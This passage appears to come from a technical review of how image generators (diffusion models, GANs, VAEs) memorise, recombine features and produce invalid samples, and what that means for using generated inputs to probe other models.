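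In another test, the team added noise to 200 training images and used SiT-XL to remove it. When they started below t = 0.8, the model consistently recovered the original image. At t = 0.8 the input is one part image to four parts noise, so recovering the original suggests memorisation. At low noise levels, recovery is weaker evidence of memorisation, because any good denoiser should return something close to the original. Running the same test on photographs outside the training set would distinguish memorisation from ordinary denoising, but the team used only training images.

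Their strongest evidence comes from changing the region that training covers. The team calculated the empirical score from only 100,000 ImageNet images. They then trained models to match that score at noisy copies of a larger set of images that included those 100,000. The additional images only provided more places where the model had to learn the direction towards one of the original 100,000, and never served as targets themselves.

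The models produced new images when the two sets were the same, but produced copies when the second set was much larger. Both a transformer and a U-Net, a common image network built mainly from convolutions, did this. The target score was identical throughout, so the lack of constraint on the models outside the shells must have contributed to the new images.

That freedom doesn't explain why the images are good. A network could extrapolate badly, and Song and colleagues say the mechanism remains unclear. Their small experiment, in which the true score was known, offers a partial explanation. They trained a network on 100 points drawn from a 20-dimensional normal distribution. Inside the shells, the network converged on the empirical score. Across the whole space, it moved towards the distribution's true score, so its departures from the training target made it more accurate.

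### Recombining patches

Kamb and Ganguli offer a more specific mechanism for convolutional networks, which process images with small sliding filters. When denoising a pixel, these networks use only a window of nearby pixels (*locality*), and they treat a window the same way wherever it appears in the image (*equivariance*).

The pair derived the best score that a network with both properties could learn. It resembles the empirical score, but it weights small patches from the training images, with a separate set of weights for each pixel. Pixels far apart can therefore move towards patches from different training images, which produces an image made of familiar patches in a new arrangement.

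Their simplest example has a training set of two images, one all black and one all white. The ordinary empirical score can only reproduce those two. With a window of 3 × 3 pixels, the patch version can produce any black-and-white image in which every pixel matches the majority colour of the window around it. A black band two pixels thick across a white image qualifies, because each black pixel has six black pixels in its window of nine, counting itself. A single black pixel on a white image doesn't qualify, because the other eight pixels in its window are white. Two training images can therefore lead to a huge number of new ones, all following a local rule that the training images also satisfy.

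Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory by giving the formula and trained networks the same starting noise and comparing the resulting images. They adjusted only the size of the window, which shrinks as noise is removed. For the best-matching network on each of four collections of small images, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96 (1 would be a perfect match), an accuracy that few theories of neural networks reach when predicting individual outputs.

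The theory also explains a familiar fault, the wrong number of limbs. Networks trained on Fashion-MNIST generated trousers with three legs and tops with three arms, and the formula often produced the same errors. In the final stages, the window is less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the image can develop into a leg regardless of how many legs are elsewhere.

The patch theory fits less well for networks with attention layers, which let distant parts of an image influence each other. On CIFAR-10, the theory's median r² for such a network was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ordinary empirical score. The network often seemed to turn the predicted mosaic into a more coherent object. Transformers, which are built on attention, are now standard for large diffusion models, so the patch theory probably only partly explains current generators.

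In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) accept that locality matters but trace it to correlations between pixels in the training images, whereas Kamb and Ganguli attribute it to the convolutional design. Lukoianov and colleagues found similar locality in the best possible linear denoiser, which has no convolutional design. Nearby pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so they help most in estimating one another.

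*Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) presents a formula that also gives each pixel its own weighted average of training images, but replaces the square window with a mask calculated from correlations in the data. The paper reports that this formula matches a trained model better than earlier formulas did. On specialised datasets, the masks looked very different from ordinary local windows.

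The disagreement affects what a generator should be able to recombine. If the network's design determines the window, the same network should combine patches at about the same scale regardless of its training data. If the training data determines the window, a generator trained on aligned faces may make distant parts of an image depend on each other, while one trained on varied photographs may combine them more freely. The better match favours the data-based account, but the design still has some effect. Kamb and Ganguli found that a U-Net and another convolutional network learned differently structured faces from the same photographs.

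### Different training sets, nearly the same images

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues tested how much a generator depends on its particular training examples. They split a collection of face photographs into non-overlapping sets, trained a network on each, and generated images with each network from the same starting noise.

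With up to 100 training images, each network produced near copies of them. With 1,000, the samples resembled training faces but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that no longer resembled the images in either training set. The training sets shared no photographs, so neither network could have produced the face by copying one.

This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that models memorise inside the shells. When trained on 100,000 images, Kadkhodaie and colleagues' network removed noise equally well from training and test images at every noise level. A model that had memorised its training images should remove noise from them more accurately than from test images. Both findings could be correct, since the two studies used different networks and data, but without a test on unseen photographs the conflict remains unresolved.

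Agreement between two networks also doesn't prove that they learned the true distribution, because networks of the same design may make the same mistakes. Kadkhodaie and colleagues distinguish a model's dependence on its training set from its distance from the true distribution. They found that their denoisers are biased towards wave-like patterns that follow the contours of an image, which suits photographs. When they trained networks on artificial images for which other patterns would have been better, the networks still retained some of the wave-like ones, a bias that came from the networks rather than the data.

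### Stopping before memorisation begins

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) attribute the lack of copying to training time. They trained U-Nets on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale images of faces and tracked the quality of the samples and the share that were copies.

A network of 4 million parameters trained on images of faces began producing good samples after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of how many faces were in the training set. It began copying its training images after roughly 300 steps per image, which is about 300,000 steps for 1,000 faces and nearly 10 million for 32,768. By these figures, good samples appear before copying only if the training set has more than about 330 faces. Larger sets give developers more time to stop training while the model still makes good new images.

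Copying began later with larger training sets even when the team used the whole set at every step, so that each image appeared equally often regardless of the set's size. This rules out the explanation that the delay comes from training on each image less often when there are more of them. The team attributes the delay to the shape of the empirical score, which has a smooth part, close to the true score, and a jagged part that depends on the individual training images. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first.

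Large training sets could delay copying far beyond any practical training run. At 300 steps per image, a model trained on ImageNet would begin to copy after about 380 million steps, while Song and colleagues trained their models for 400,000. The rate may not hold for a different network and dataset, but the gap is nearly a thousandfold. Bonnaire and colleagues add that if the training set is large enough for the size of the network, the network cannot represent the jagged part and never begins to copy.

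Training time cannot be the whole explanation, because Song and colleagues made models switch from generating new images to generating copies by varying only the region that training covered. Still, Marion and Wu confirmed the main pattern on CIFAR-10, where the training time before memorisation began grew in proportion to the number of training images. Larger networks memorised sooner but also made better images before that point.

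Marion and Wu think early stopping largely explains why large diffusion models don't memorise, and that the open question is what the models learn before memorisation begins. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* treats it as unresolved whether diffusion models truly generalise at all. Several experiments have produced samples that are clearly not copies, which supports Marion and Wu on the narrower point that diffusion models can avoid memorising. But none of the theories fully explains why those samples look realistic.

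### How much do image generators copy?

In *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026) measured the change from copying training images to producing new ones on a larger scale. They trained diffusion models of four sizes on sets of 10 to 100,000 ImageNet images, and counted a sample as memorised if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

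With the smallest training sets, nearly all samples were memorised. The share fell to half and then to zero as the sets grew, and larger networks needed more images to reach zero. The team used the results from the three smaller networks to predict that the largest, with 83 million parameters, would produce no memorised samples when trained on 250,000 images, and they found none.

Generators trained on just enough images to stop copying produced samples that were new but blurred. The samples also had a poor Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure of how closely a set of generated images resembles real ones. Training on more images made the samples more realistic. A researcher who checks only that a generator doesn't copy could therefore end up probing a model with blurry inputs.

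A good FID doesn't prove that samples are new either. While the models in this study were still copying, their FID improved as the training set grew, because a larger set of copies covers more of the real distribution. Marion and Wu found the same weakness when they measured the distance from generated images to the training set and to the test set. The two distances stayed almost equal even as the model went from producing new images to producing copies.

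Counting copies by distance can also miss memorised images. If a training set contains two identical photographs, a perfect copy is equally close to both, so the one-third rule does not count it as memorised. This matters for commercial generators because their developers collect images from the web, where popular pictures appear many times.

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) reported recovering training images from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. Gizmodo gave the paper's memorisation rate as 0.03%. That figure is low, but it is nearly four years old, and any such rate depends on the prompts and on what counts as a copy.

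Removing duplicates from the training data has since reduced exact copying, which *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) describes as much rarer in newer models trained on deduplicated data. Partial copying has been harder to remove. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) identified "template verbatims", generated images that reproduce most of a training image but change some of it. He extracted training images from several generators, including Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4, and found template verbatims even in systems whose developers had removed duplicates.

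*Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) found recognisable traces of training images in the later Stable Diffusion 3.5, such as a person in a specific pose, where the full template no longer appeared. Partial copies are a particular problem for probing because a novelty check that counts changed pixels can classify them as new.

Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, studied a broader kind of dependence. They built a diffusion model from separate components, each trained on a different but overlapping part of the data. By switching off the components trained on a given image, they could find out what the model would have produced without that image. As the training set grew, fewer outputs depended on any single source.

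The pair published further results in August 2026. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) calls the effect "attribution decay". Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) takes one picture from a model trained on works by 744 artists and shows the versions the model would have produced without each artist in turn. The website Kaptur reports that the researchers checked their method against 1,282 models trained from scratch. It also reports that in models trained on tens of thousands of images, the training image most similar to an output was almost never its cause.

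The training image nearest to a sample is thus a poor guide to where the sample came from, though it can still show that the sample is a copy. But a sample that doesn't depend on any single training image may still be typical of the training data. If a training set contains thousands of similar street scenes, removing one will hardly affect the streets the generator produces.

### What kind of novelty to expect

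The patch theory predicts new arrangements of familiar pieces. Song and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They argue that when a model extrapolates beyond the shells, it is geometrically interpolating between training images. Whether the result makes sense depends on which images the network treats as neighbours.

They illustrate this with four training points on a line, two triangles on the left and two squares on the right. The inner triangle is closer to the inner square than to the other triangle. A standard network filled the gap between the inner triangle and the inner square, producing points that belonged to neither group. When they described the same training points by angle and distance from the centre, the network instead filled the gaps between points of the same kind.

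These mechanisms give good reason to expect new combinations and in-between cases, some of which may fall outside the support, but much less reason to expect objects whose parts appear nowhere in the training data. Experiments are needed to determine how far recombination extends to missing or rare situations.

A generator also extrapolates when it produces a sample unlike its training examples. When a researcher uses a diffusion model to generate unfamiliar inputs for testing another model, the diffusion model spends most of the process on partly denoised images unlike any it was trained on. VAEs and GANs don't generate images by denoising, but a search that pushes their latent vectors to unusual values creates a similar problem.

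A generator's behavior in these regions depends on its design as well as its training data. Song and colleagues compared models trained with and without REPA, a technique that aligns a diffusion model's internal features with those of an existing image-recognition network. REPA barely changed the learned score inside the shells but changed it greatly outside, and it made the samples more realistic. Two generators trained on the same photographs can therefore behave almost identically on noisy copies of them but produce different images for the probed model. Repeating a search with a generator of a different design would help show which of the probed model's reactions depend on how one generator behaves outside the shells.

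## Which samples fall outside the real data, and why?

Some new samples from generators could never occur in reality, such as a hand with seven fingers or a chess position that breaks the rules. GANs, VAEs and diffusion models all make such errors. The causes differ between these model families and determine where the errors occur.

### Crossing the gap between clusters

Realistic inputs may form separate clusters with few in between, as clean handwritten 0s and 6s do. GANs and VAEs cannot keep such clusters fully apart. Both turn a latent vector into a sample through a continuous function, so a small change to the vector makes a small change to the sample. The latent vectors usually come from a normal distribution, which has no gaps. If some vectors produce 0s and others produce 6s, the vectors between them must produce shapes that are neither.

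The share of samples that land in the gap depends on how steep the generator can be. A network's *Lipschitz constant* L is its maximum slope, so moving the latent vector by a distance h changes the output by at most Lh. Suppose the latent vector is a single standard normal number, L is 20, and two equally common clusters lie 1.8 apart. Crossing the gap then takes a stretch of latent numbers at least 1.8 / 20 = 0.09 wide. To produce both clusters equally often, the generator has to cross at the centre of the normal distribution, where the density is about 0.4. A stretch 0.09 wide there contains about 0.09 × 0.4 = 3.6% of latent numbers, so at least that share of samples falls in the gap.

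If the generator crossed near z = 2 instead, only about 0.5% of samples would fall in the gap, but only about 2% would come from the second cluster. GANs often underrepresent part of the data in this way, a fault known as *mode collapse*.

In *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (2020), Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues proved a general version of this limit. Longer latent vectors don't help, because a flat boundary through the middle of a normal distribution is already the smallest boundary that divides it in half. More clusters make the problem worse because they add boundaries. In a two-dimensional test with 25 widely separated clusters, the share of valid samples fell close to zero.

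A generator's output changes fastest where it crosses a gap in the real data, so its slope helps locate bad samples. When Tanielian and colleagues ranked a GAN's images by slope, the steepest included digits halfway between 0 and 6 and shoes with unrealistic shapes. Discarding the steepest 20% of its MNIST samples raised the share of valid samples, meaning those close to real images, from 91.2% to 93.3%. By those figures, the filter discarded nearly five valid samples for every invalid one.

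Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, calculated how steep a generator must be to fit separate clusters exactly. For two equal normal clusters with a standard deviation of 1 and centres 20 apart, their formula gives a slope of at least e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. They trained a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model on these clusters. The VAE put many samples in the gap, the GAN avoided the gap but missed parts of the clusters, and the diffusion model appeared to avoid both problems.

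A diffusion model can make a much sharper transition because it applies its network many times, and the slopes multiply. For example, a thousand steps that each stretch distances by 1% stretch them about 21,000-fold in total. GANs can get a similar benefit by using several generators that each learn their own cluster, as *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proposed.

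Salmona and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether natural photographs form separate clusters. All three of their generators did better on real 3s and 7s than on artificial clusters, probably because the gap between handwritten 3s and 7s is smaller. An odd shape between two digits may therefore be rare in real handwriting rather than impossible.

### Holes in a VAE's latent space

A second problem with VAEs is that the decoder trains on latent vectors from the encoder but generates new images from random vectors drawn from a standard normal distribution. Some regions, called *prior holes*, have high density under that distribution even though the encoder almost never uses them. Training doesn't constrain the decoder's output there, and *A Contrastive Learning Approach for Training Variational Autoencoder Priors* (Aneja, Schwing and colleagues, 2020) reports that the resulting images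 are corrupted.

The usual training loss allows holes because it acts on each image separately. *Distribution Matching Variational AutoEncoder* (2025) explains that the loss pulls each image's latent distribution towards the standard normal but doesn't explicitly constrain the mixture of these distributions. The encoder can therefore keep different images in separate spots, with empty space between them.

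Large holes can also add little to the KL divergence. *D2C* (2021) constructs a case in which the encoder leaves nearly half of the normal distribution unused. Confining a distribution to half of its probability gives a KL divergence of ln 2, or about 0.7 nats (the unit for KL with natural logarithms). *D2C* cites a divergence of around 2,810 nats for NVAE, a large image VAE, so a hole covering half the distribution could easily go unnoticed in the total.

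In *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs*, Dutta, Amballa and colleagues (2025) measured how much holes worsen a VAE's samples. They trained an ordinary VAE, then a second model that draws latent vectors from the regions the encoder uses. FID, for which lower is better, fell from 19.3 to 8.1 on MNIST and from 108.6 to 76.4 on CIFAR-10. The second stage doesn't change the decoder, so the improvement comes from better latent vectors. But the decoder also has faults. In the study by Aneja and colleagues, even a VAE's reconstructions of real faces had an FID of 36.0.

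Another weakness of the KL penalty in Rupprecht and colleagues' Atari search is that it does not steer the search away from holes, because holes lie where the standard normal distribution has high density.

GANs have no encoder, but a search can still find ordinary-looking latent vectors that produce images unlike the training data. Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019), in *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, took GANs trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and searched for latent vectors that would reproduce images from five other datasets. Many results closely resembled their targets. The search penalised vectors whose statistics differed from those of random ones, and 100% of the vectors for these GANs passed a statistical test designed to detect non-random vectors.

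Longer latent vectors improved the match. With normal latent vectors, the average squared error fell by about two-thirds when the length rose from 100 to 512. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so a 512-number vector gives the search one number for every six colour values. Random sampling would practically never find these vectors, but a program that searches for extreme responses from a probed model uses the same kind of optimisation as this search.

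Diffusion models avoid prior holes by design, as *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) explains. Training adds noise until nothing recognisable remains, so the pure noise that starts generation matches the noisiest training inputs. Errors arise later, when partly denoised images drift away from the thin shells that training covers.

### Are real images among a GAN's possible outputs?

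Researchers often assume that GANs have learned the data manifold because their images are so convincing. Friedman and Weiss (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, tested this assumption by searching for the latent vector whose output came closest to a given image. They chose GANs with excellent scores for realism, including StyleGAN-XL, which has an FID of 1.94 on ImageNet.

As a control, the pair first searched for images that the GANs had generated, and found nearly exact copies. The error was about ten times larger for training images. The closest output to a training photograph of a bird was typically a realistic picture of a different bird. The images a GAN can produce include few of the photographs it was trained on.

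Another test used a StyleGAN-XL trained only on blue herons. Many photographs of sports cars were as close to its outputs as photographs of birds were. The outputs closest to the car photographs reproduced the background without the car. Plain-coloured images and some pictures of house numbers from the SVHN dataset were even closer than the bird photographs.

These results measure how far real images are from the GAN's outputs, which reveals little about how realistic those outputs are. The bird generator still produces birds from random latent vectors. But researchers can't judge whether an input is realistic by its distance from the GAN's outputs, because a car would often score as well as a bird. And if a probe starts from a real photograph, but researchers replace it with the GAN's closest match before altering it, they may be studying the probed model's response to a different bird.

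The distance tests covered only GANs, and the search used their original latent vectors, not the intermediate ones that StyleGAN models also have. Most large image generators now use diffusion, and one comparison suggests that the findings may not carry over to them. Friedman and Weiss estimated the probability density that several models assign to unseen CIFAR-10 images. StyleGAN-XL scored −7.27 bits per dimension and a diffusion model scored −2.99 (higher is better), although StyleGAN-XL had the better FID. The GAN's figure depends on an assumption about noise, which they had to add because a GAN defines no density over the full image space. The gap is large, but settling the question would require running the same distance tests on diffusion models.

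### Training that rewards coverage

Many generators learn by *maximum likelihood*, which means raising the probability they give to the training examples. With unlimited data, this minimises the KL divergence from the real distribution p to the model's distribution q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x) / q(x))

The sum weights each input by its real probability, so it penalizes a model much more for missing real inputs than for producing impossible ones. A model that puts 10% of its probability on impossible inputs but otherwise matches the real data has a divergence of ln(1 / 0.9), or about 0.11 nats. If a model instead produces nothing impossible but gives one-tenth of the real cases a millionth of their true probability, its divergence is about 1.29 nats, roughly 12 times as much.

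The divergence also doesn't depend on what the impossible inputs look like. It would be the same whether the 10% were faces with slightly mismatched ears or random dots. *Adaptive Density Estimation for Generative Models* (2019) says that maximum likelihood measures "*how much* mass goes off the training data, not *where* it goes". VAEs and diffusion models use related objectives. A GAN's discriminator penalises unrealistic samples directly, which helps explain why GANs tend to miss parts of the data instead.

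A popular remedy in diffusion models is *classifier-free guidance*, which steers each denoising step more strongly towards the requested class or prompt. *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (2024) shows that a small model produced many extremely unlikely samples without guidance, and that guidance eliminated them but reduced diversity. This is a problem for anyone testing another model, because guidance removes the rare but possible cases they want along with the impossible ones.

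The trade-off between quality and coverage may not be permanent. *Expanding the Quality-Coverage Frontier with Competitive Flow Matching* (2026) gives the generator an extra random code, which lets it make several different predictions from the same noisy image instead of one compromise. With this change, guidance improved quality while largely preserving coverage.

### How diffusion models fill the gaps

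Diffusion models can make sharp transitions between clusters, but not perfectly sharp ones. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers from three narrow clusters centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. When they generated 100 million samples, some fell between the clusters, where the true distribution has practically no probability. They call this *mode interpolation* (a mode is a peak in the distribution).

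Training on more data reduced the number of stray samples. Moving the third cluster from 3 to 4 also left far fewer strays between it and the second cluster. On a two-dimensional grid of 25 clusters, strays appeared only between nearest neighbours.

In these examples, the true score function changes abruptly between clusters, at the point where the nearest cluster switches. The network learned a smoother version, which causes some samples to land in the gap. When Aithal and colleagues generated samples with the true score instead, they found no samples between the clusters.

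Such errors can be too rare to see in an ordinary chart, which may be why Salmona and colleagues saw none with their diffusion model. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues, 2026) measured a rate of about 5 in 100,000 in a similar test with three clusters.

Errors are far more common in generated images. Aithal and colleagues made a dataset in which each image could contain a triangle in the first column, a square in the second and a pentagon in the third, but never two of the same shape. About 5% of the images generated by a model trained on this dataset had a repeated shape. They also trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands, and some of the hands it generated had missing or extra fingers, with up to eight fingers on a hand.

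It is less certain that smoothing causes these errors. Nobody can compute the true score for photographs of hands, so the team could not repeat its decisive test. Kamb and Ganguli attribute three-legged trousers to locality, which could also produce repeated squares and extra fingers. Smoothing and locality could both contribute.

Bhosale and colleagues provide some evidence for smoothing in images. They added a term to the training loss that favours a less smooth score, then counted invalid samples using fixed rules or, for hands, human inspection.

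| Images | What makes a sample invalid | Standard pixel model | With the sharper score | Standard latent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboards | Illegal position | 71.0% | 56.0% | 11.7% |
| Playing cards | Wrong colour, symbol or number of symbols | 22.4% | 2.3% | 17.6% |
| Simple shapes | Repeated, missing or misplaced shape | 29.5% | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| Hands | Missing, extra or malformed fingers | 23.3% | 5.2% | 19.7% |

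The latent model runs diffusion on compressed images. Another table in the paper lists a rate of 11% for the standard pixel model on hands, so the size of that improvement is uncertain.

Sharpening the score helped in every case, but 56% of the chessboards remained illegal. Whether a chess position is legal depends on the whole board, so a picture can show every piece clearly in an illegal position. Error rates also differ widely between datasets, so no single rate describes a generator.

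Without any smoothing, a model would learn the exact empirical score and only copy its training images. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, shows that smoothing can also place new samples between training points along the data's own subspace, where they may be valid. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) notes that not every interpolation is an error, and that users sometimes want combinations of attributes that the training data lack. The aim is therefore to sharpen the score across the gaps between modes without sharpening it everywhere. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) tries to do this by using the score's second derivative to locate those gaps.

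### Detecting errors from the denoising process

At each step, a diffusion model predicts what the finished image will look like. Aithal and colleagues noticed that this prediction settles early for valid samples but keeps changing for invalid ones. They measured the prediction's variance over a range of steps and discarded samples for which it was high.

| Data | Invalid samples removed | Valid samples kept |
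|---|---|---|
| Three clusters on a line | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Simple shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

The hands result comes from about 130 images that the team labelled, 40 as invalid and 88 as valid. At those rates the filter would keep 8 invalid hands and about 71 valid ones, so 10% of the remaining images would be invalid. Later work has nevertheless adopted the measure. For example, *When to Lock Attention* (2026) applies it to video.

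The filter has an advantage for probing because it doesn't use the probed model's response. It may still remove unusual but valid samples, and the experiments with hands don't show whether the 19% of valid images it discarded were the more unusual ones.

### Why high likelihood doesn't mean realistic

A more general safeguard would be to calculate each sample's likelihood under a generative model and discard the unlikely ones. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues showed in 2018 that this can fail. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) summarises their result as showing that models trained by maximum likelihood can give higher average likelihood to a different dataset than to test images from the dataset they were trained on.

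Friedman and Weiss found the same problem in GANs. Their heron generator gave higher density to house numbers and plain-coloured images than to unseen photographs of herons. Among the images they examined, those with large flat areas and little contrast had the highest density.

A model can rarely produce samples from a region of high density, because the region may contain very little total probability. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, which is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads. Yet 100 heads will almost never come up, because it is only one sequence and vastly more sequences have about 60 heads. Similarly, a plain grey image can have a higher density than any photograph of a heron even if the model practically never generates it.

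In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues proposed checking for typical likelihood instead of high likelihood. A batch of N inputs passes if its average log density is close to the average for the model's own samples:

|(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ) + H| ≤ ε

Here H is the entropy, which equals minus the average log density of the model's samples, and ε is the tolerance. In the coin example, 100 heads would fail because its likelihood is far too high.

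Testing for typicality answers the objection that high density alone is not a fault, but the GANs still did poorly. Friedman and Weiss set the tolerance so that 95% of batches of 50 generated images would pass. The training images failed the test for every GAN they studied, and images of house numbers sometimes came closer to passing than the training images did. A filter based on this test would reject the real data and keep the GAN's own samples, even flawed ones.

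The test also reduces a batch to one number, so 60 heads followed by 40 tails would pass, although the order is suspicious. Likewise, an impossible image may have an ordinary log density, and a batch can pass because images with unusually high and low densities cancel out.

Researchers disagree about the cause of the problem. Nalisnick and colleagues focused on differences in variance between datasets, while *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* attributes it to the likelihood objective, which favours coverage. On either account, errors in a model also affect the likelihood scores it calculates, so these scores are weak evidence that a sample belongs to the real data.

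### How a search multiplies the generator's errors

There is no general reason to expect a generator's errors to match the inputs on which the probed model fails in use. The generator and its training determine where a GAN crosses between clusters, where a VAE has holes and which images a diffusion model blends. The probed model's failures depend on its own training and the inputs it encounters. For example, a driving model may be weakest in heavy snow, while the generator's worst errors are cars fused with lorries.

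A search can make even rare generator errors dominate the results. In the worked example, 3.6% of samples fall between two clusters. If a classifier were undecided about half of those but only about one in 1,000 of the valid samples, 95% of the samples that left it undecided would come from the gap. With a generator that makes a tenth as many errors, the figure would still be 64%.

The classifier does give those undecided responses, but most of them would be to shapes it may never receive in use. People can catch some of these shapes by judging whether each image is valid, if the fault is visible. They would probably spot a shape halfway between 0 and 6, but many would miss an illegal chess position.

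## Can a generator show situations that its training data lacked?

A collection of driving videos might contain snow and palm trees but never both in one scene. Generators can often combine familiar features like these. The collection might also show only three overturned lorries among a million upright ones, and researchers can steer generators to produce such rare cases more often. But if no car in the videos goes faster than 120 kilometres per hour, a generator will probably fail to show realistic motion at higher speeds, because generators mostly fail at motion beyond the range of their training data.

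### Combinations of familiar features

In *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) ran an early controlled test on GANs and VAEs. They drew coloured discs that varied in size (5 values), horizontal and vertical position (9 values each) and proportion of red (5 values), giving 2,025 possible combinations. They trained generators on pictures showing only 10 to 400 of these combinations and checked which ones appeared in the samples.

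With 10 or 20 combinations in the training set, the generators reproduced those and almost nothing else. With about 100, or 5% of the possible total, they still covered nearly all the training combinations but also produced many new ones. The same happened with pictures of three-digit handwritten numbers. The result depended on how many different combinations the pictures showed. Using a network eight times larger made almost no difference, and neither did halving or doubling the number of pictures. A likely reason is that 20 random combinations include each horizontal position only about twice, which is little evidence that position and colour vary independently, while 100 combinations include each position about 11 times.

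Not every new combination is possible in reality. Zhao and colleagues give the example that swans are not black, although Australia does have black swans. A generator that combines features freely could correctly produce a black swan, but it could also produce a horse with antlers.

Generators can also produce values of a single feature that their training data lacked. Generators trained only on pictures of six dots produced pictures with four to nine dots. When every training disc was either 30% or 40% red, generated discs were most often about 35% red.

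Diffusion models also recombine features, but *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* describes the ability as inconsistent.

The 2025 paper tested which design choices affect a generator's ability to show situations that its training data lacked. Continuous training objectives helped, but compressing images into discrete codes made no significant difference.

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues tested whether video generators can handle new combinations of objects. They used a simulator in which objects such as balls, bars and jars fall and collide. Each video contained a red ball and four of eight other object types, which allows 70 groups. The team trained diffusion models on 6, 30 or 60 groups and tested them on 10 groups left out of training. The models generated the rest of each video from its first frame,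 and ten people judged whether the result obeyed physical laws.

| Generator | Groups in training | Judged wrong, familiar groups | Judged wrong, new groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| Larger | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| Larger | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| Smaller | 60 | 3% | 24% |

The six groups in the smallest training set were chosen so that every pair of object types appeared together at least once. Two-thirds of the videos of new groups still looked wrong, so training on every pair was not enough. Each group came with 100,000 videos, so the larger training sets had both more groups and more videos. But the generator trained on six groups did well on new videos of those same groups, which suggests that having too few groups hurt it more than having too few videos.

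When its training data had very little variety, a generator failed completely to recombine familiar features. Kang and colleagues trained it on red balls and blue squares, then gave it opening frames showing a blue ball or a red square. In all 1,400 tests, the generator kept the colour and changed the shape, turning the blue ball into a square and the red square into a ball. In similar tests with other pairs of features, colour took priority over size, size over speed, and speed over shape. A researcher who requests an unusual combination should therefore check that the generator hasn't replaced it with a familiar one.

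### Steering towards rare cases

A generator that matches its training data produces rare cases as rarely as the data do, so drawing random samples and keeping the unusual ones is slow. Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022), in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, found that collecting 5,000 images this way from the rarest range they timed would take about 17 days on one A100 graphics processor. Their sampler, which steers generation toward rare images, took under three days.

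To steer towards rare images, the program needs a measure of rarity. The diffusion model's own likelihood estimates agreed poorly with other density measures and with human judgement, so the team used the internal features of a classifier. They described each class y by the mean μᵧ and covariance Cᵧ of its training images' features, and defined a *hardness score* for an image x with features f(x):

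H(x, y) = ½[(f(x) − μᵧ)ᵀ Cᵧ⁻¹ (f(x) − μᵧ) + ln det Cᵧ + k ln 2π]

Here k is the number of features. Within a class, only the first term changes from one image to another. It grows as an image's features move away from the class average, and it grows faster in directions where the class normally varies little.

The sampler then works as follows:

1. Start from random noise.
2. Take an ordinary denoising step. The diffusion model predicts the mean m and variance V of a slightly cleaner image, and the program draws an image from that distribution.
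3. Find the direction that most increases the hardness score for the requested class relative to the other classes. Scale it to length 1, multiply it by αV and add it to the image.
4. Find the direction that makes a second classifier more confident that the image is real. This classifier has learned to tell real images from the diffusion model's ordinary samples. Scale the direction to length 1, multiply it by βV and add it.
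5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the image is finished, leaving out the random noise and both pushes in the last step.

Each step except the last therefore computes

xₜ₋₁ = m + V^½ z + αV n₁ + βV n₂

where z is random noise and n₁ and n₂ are the two directions. Without the second push, a large α produces bad images, because a badly drawn dog also has unusual features for a dog. The team set both α and β to 0.5.

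Sehwag and colleagues checked separately for rarity, realism and copying. The sampler was designed to increase the hardness score, so that score alone couldn't confirm rarity. They also measured the average distance to the five nearest neighbours and the *local outlier factor*, which compares the density around an image with the density around its neighbours. They took these measurements with a different network from the one that steered the sampler. By all three measures, the samples came from sparser regions than ordinary samples did.

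They measured realism by *precision*, roughly the share of generated images that fall within the region occupied by real ones. Raising β with α fixed increased precision. To look for copies, they compared 50,000 samples with 1.2 million training images. The average distance from a sample to its nearest training image was 0.42, compared with 0.29 for real photographs outside the training set, and none of the 500 closest pairs contained a copy.

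The larger distance is good evidence against widespread copying, but it doesn't show that the samples were free of defects, since a defective image would also be far from every real one. Precision helps detect defective images, though a real photograph could be unusual enough to fail the same test. The sampler also produced rare images through uninteresting changes, such as zooming in, changing the colours or replacing the background. The network that measures rarity rates these images as unusual, but they may not be the rare cases a tester needs.

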